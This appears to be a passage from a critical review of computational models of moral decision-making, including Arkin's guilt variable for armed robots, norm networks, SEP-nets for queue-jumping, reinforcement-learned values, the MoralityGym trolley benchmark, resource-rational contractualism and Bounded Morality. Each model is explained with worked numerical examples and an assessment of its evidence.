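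"Excess" means harm beyond what the target's military importance allows, and *a* is lower for more important missions. In a simulated patrol, a drone that had predicted no harm to civilians bombed a target, killing two civilians and badly damaging a nearby building. No friendly soldiers died, the other three weights were 1, 50 and 25, and *a* was 0.75. With each kind of excess scored as 1, the guilt added was 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75.

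Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. When total guilt reaches 100, the robot loses all its weapons but can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it, so a second error of the same size would bring the total to 115.5 and disarm the robot.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the structure of the formula is also odd. The two deaths contributed only 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets. If the robot had predicted the deaths correctly and the target's importance had allowed them, they would have added at most 1.5 to its guilt. The variable measures something closer to unpleasant surprise than to guilt. On a mission important enough to reduce *a* to 0.25, the original error would have added only 19.25.

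The formula adapts a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin and colleagues use it to calculate an amount of guilt instead, so evidence for the original model doesn't support theirs. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* makes the more practical objection that guilt activates only after an atrocity. The logic engine is supposed to prevent the first atrocity, so guilt can at best make a second less likely.

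Simulated guilt is a single number connected to the weapons by readable if-then rules, so the robot's own record becomes another symbol. This is probably an advantage in an armed robot, because a commander can check in advance what will happen at each level of guilt. Arkin and colleagues tested it only in simulation, as a proof of concept, and did not compare it with how guilt changes people's behaviour.

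### Norms that a setting activates

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues observe that people know a great many norms but need only a few at a time. In a *norm network*, the features of a setting activate a set of norms together. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) draws on an account by Paul Bello and Malle in which a norm has five parts: a behaviour, a context, how common the behaviour is in the community, how strong the norm is, and whether the norm prescribes the behaviour or prohibits it.

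In the invented network below, each feature of a hospital ward adds to or subtracts from a norm's activation, and the norm applies when its activation reaches 1.

| Norm | Patient in bed | Dim lights | Fire alarm | Total at night | Total at night with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak quietly | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Ask before touching a patient | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
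| Lead people outside | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

On an ordinary night, the robot speaks quietly and asks before it touches anyone. When the alarm sounds, the norms for both behaviors drop below 1, and the robot follows the norm about leading people outside instead. Norms can also activate one another. If "close doors gently" gets 0.6 from the bed and the lights and another 0.5 whenever "speak quietly" applies, it reaches 1.1 on a quiet night but not during a fire.

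Non-monotonic logic can produce the same changes, but a programmer has to write each exception. In a network, the exceptions follow from the weights, which a machine could learn from people's reports of what is appropriate in different places. The norms are still explicit, so the network combines symbols with a non-symbolic way of selecting them. It can't respond to anything it has no node for, such as a patient's grief. An active norm also doesn't guarantee that a person will follow it, since some of the seminary students who were running late may well have had the duty to help in mind as they hurried past.

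### When people accept queue-jumping

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) started from data on the norm against jumping queues. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The 25 cases included a customer who had dropped his soup spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar and a traveller whose flight left in three hours.

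Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable in each case. They rated how it would affect the first, middle and last person in the queue, everyone in the queue together, and the queue-jumper. They also judged how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, a test known as *universalisation*.

Agreement varied gradually from case to case, whereas a simple rule such as "you may go ahead if you aren't asking for the main service" would have divided the cases into two clear groups. Acceptance was most closely related to the answers about universalisation, and the benefit to the queue-jumper made no detectable difference.

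To represent this, Awad and colleagues extended an existing tool called a *CP-net*, a diagram of preferences that depend on one another. An example is preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. A CP-net has no place for facts that nobody chooses, such as being at an airport, or for estimates of what will happen. Their *SEP-net* therefore has three kinds of variable:

- **Scenario variables** record the place and the reason for jumping the queue.
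- **Evaluation variables** hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person would be.
- **Preference variables** hold the verdict, which can depend on both of the others.

In an invented example, the scenario is "deli, dropped spoon". An evaluation function estimates the effect of everyone doing the same at −2, on a scale from −50 to +50, and a table labels anything above −10 "acceptable". For a newcomer who wants a sandwich, the estimate might be −30 and the verdict "not acceptable". The verdict can also depend directly on the place, without any estimate. Awad and colleagues use the route with an estimate to represent the slow thinking of dual-process theory, and the direct route to represent the fast thinking.

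The evidence for the direct route is weak. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, but almost all the reasons differed too. The airport scenarios had no dropped soup spoon, for example, and the deli scenarios had no flight to miss. The difference in verdicts could therefore come from the reasons rather than the place. Awad and colleagues also compared every pair of reasons on seven ratings, making 2,100 comparisons in total. At their cut-off of 0.05, about 105 would look significant by chance even if reasons had no effect.

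Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts and half did so afterwards, and the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already weighed the consequences in their heads. But Haidt would expect the same result if people judged first and then chose ratings to match. With only about 50 people for each combination of place and order, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

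A SEP-net treats context as just another symbol, because the designer lists every place and reason in advance. Awad and colleagues tested which variables depend on which, but did not report how accurately the finished network predicts verdicts. They also asked people only what they considered acceptable and did not observe how people behave in queues.

### Values learned from results

Other designers leave out most of the rules and use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) draws its account of human moral judgement from the same field. The philosopher Julia Haas proposed in 2020 that artificial agents could learn moral value this way in simple simulated worlds. In the one she described in most detail, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair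 dealing.

In a hypothetical example, an agent divides ten coins with a partner. Taking five earns it a reward of 5. Taking eight makes the partner protest, which reduces the agent's reward by 4, leaving 8 − 4 = 4. Under the learning rule in Cushman's account, the stored value of taking eight gradually approaches 4 and that of taking five approaches 5, so the agent settles on the equal split. If the partner later stops protesting, taking eight would earn 8, but the agent keeps splitting the coins equally out of habit and won't discover this unless it happens to take eight again.

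This agent contains no rule about fairness, so its choices don't come from symbolic inference. But whether it learns to be fair depends on the penalty the designer sets for a protest. If the designer had set it at 2, taking eight would have earned 6, and the agent would have learned to be greedy. Richter's complaint about neural networks applies here too, because the learning can't justify the goal it serves. Haas's paper was a theoretical proposal, so it doesn't show that such an agent would behave as people do.

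Jakob Stenseke built *artificial virtuous agents*, in which each virtue is a learned disposition to respond in a certain way to a kind of situation. The agents adjust their dispositions through experience, guided by a reward that represents flourishing, the goal of life in Aristotle's ethics. Stenseke tested them in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by taking more than its share but all of them suffer if everyone does. The agents learned to cooperate, which shows that dispositions can solve a problem of cooperation without explicit moral rules. But the designer still decides what counts as flourishing, and a simulated society can't show how real people would treat a shared resource.

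Rosen and colleagues tested how well reinforcement learners follow a stated order of norms. Their benchmark has 98 small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. In one, five people will die unless the agent acts. It can divert the trolley, which then kills three, or push one person in front of it, which kills only that person. The score is a weighted average over the norms, and the norm with priority gets nearly all the weight. With two norms and the benchmark's example settings, the weights are 200 and 1. The scores for the three actions follow from this:

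| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if limiting deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The designer's ordering determines whether the agent should divert the trolley or push someone. In the first ordering, saving two lives by diverting the trolley is worth only 0.002, so an agent can score very well and still let two people die needlessly.

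Agents trained only to reach their destination often did badly. In the standard switch case, one scored 0.037, while an agent that acted at random scored 0.297. When Rosen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for breaking norms from the reward, the score rose to 0.935. This method did best in all the scenarios they reported, which is unsurprising because the penalty came from the same norms as the score. A high score doesn't always require learning. In one case involving self-sacrifice, the random agent scored 0.955, higher than the 0.849 of an agent trained to keep its violations below a limit, probably because pushing someone takes several deliberate steps.

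### Choosing a method by its cost

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman combine several of these ideas in a theory called *resource-rational contractualism*. On their view, the ideal answer to a moral problem is whatever the people affected would agree to if they could bargain for as long as they liked. Such bargaining is usually impossible, so people approximate it. They may imagine what the others would accept, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or follow a rule. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking some coffee from a colleague's desk. The rule forbids it, but someone who quickly imagines the negotiation may conclude that the colleague would agree, because the colleague will want a similar favour one day.

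People choose between these methods according to effort and accuracy. One simple way to write this, with invented numbers, is

value of a method = stakes × accuracy − effort

Suppose following a rule is 80% accurate and takes 1 unit of effort, while imagining a negotiation is 95% accurate and takes 4. If a method's value is its accuracy times the stakes, minus the effort, then the rule is better at stakes of 10 (7 versus 5.5) and the negotiation is better at stakes of 100 (91 versus 79). They are equal at stakes of 20. The same person may therefore follow rules in one situation and bend them in another without any change of values.

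Critics made a fundamental objection to the theory in June 2026 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published it with more than two dozen commentaries. They argue that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside and don't feel free to modify or ignore them. Parties to a bargain can change its terms whenever they all agree. If the experience of being bound from outside is the most distinctive feature of morality, a theory of bargaining leaves out what most needs explaining. Defenders can answer that a rule may work as a stored agreement even if nobody experiences it as one. That would explain why people have such rules, but not why breaking one feels worse than backing out of a deal.

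A more easily tested objection is that the theory implies people should put in more effort when the stakes are high, yet in life-and-death dilemmas they often stick to a simple rule. Critics suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone signals trustworthiness, which fits the answers Railton's students gave about their roommates. The theory might accommodate this by counting damage to reputation as a harm, but that harm would then have to be measured independently, or the theory could explain any result.

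The theory also doesn't specify how a mind stores an agreement. One commentary suggests that agreements resemble small computer programs that can handle uncertainty, such as "you may take this if you are confident that the owner wouldn't mind". If so, the theory would make explicit rules central to moral thought again. Context would affect both the choice of method and the probabilities inside each rule.

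Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse the same limits from the side of the problem. A moral problem has *breadth*, the number of people and relationships that an agent represents separately, and *depth*, the number of steps ahead that it works out. Their basic model of the cost is

cost = α × breadth + β × breadth × depth^*p*

An agent can't exceed its budget. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, an agent that represents 10 people and relationships can look 9 steps ahead. With 20 it can look 4 steps ahead, and with 50 only 1.

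Their worked example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction reduces polarisation at once but causes resentment, which spreads slowly. The table shows how good each policy looks, and higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
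|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because the resentment hasn't spread through the network by then. Kanwal and colleagues call the long-run loss from this mistake, about 0.32, *moral regret*. Too little breadth causes the same loss, because a moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as a single group can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks.

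Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as different ways to use limited mental resources. Utilitarians consider many people, contractualists consider a few in depth, and virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions that don't require looking ahead. They conclude that AI developers should expand a system's capacity for moral reasoning instead of copying human judgements, which reflect human limits.

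The model can formally represent some failures to notice. A hurried student has a smaller budget, and might save effort by not representing the man in the doorway at all. But the model doesn't predict that he would leave out the man rather than the appointment. It also assumes that the agent already knows what is good for everyone and how each action will affect them. Bounded Morality represents people, relationships and effects explicitly, so it still uses symbolic inference, but with limits. Kanwal and colleagues illustrated the model with calculations and collected no data from people.

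*A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory of moral decision-making* comes closest to testing a model against human behavior. It describes a program that learns from results how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to costs and benefits. A large online experiment on how people learn to make moral decisions confirmed the model's predictions. This supports the idea that experience changes how people decide as well as what they decide, though an online experiment differs considerably from making decisions in a hospital ward.

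Nobody has yet shown that any of these designs predicts conduct better than a logic engine, a preference aggregator or a language model would. More realistic psychology doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the kidney studies, a model built to follow people's actual decision process was barely more accurate than ordinary regression. A convincing test would record each model's predictions and then put people in a real situation, such as the alley at Princeton. It would also include a simple regression whose only input is how late each person is.
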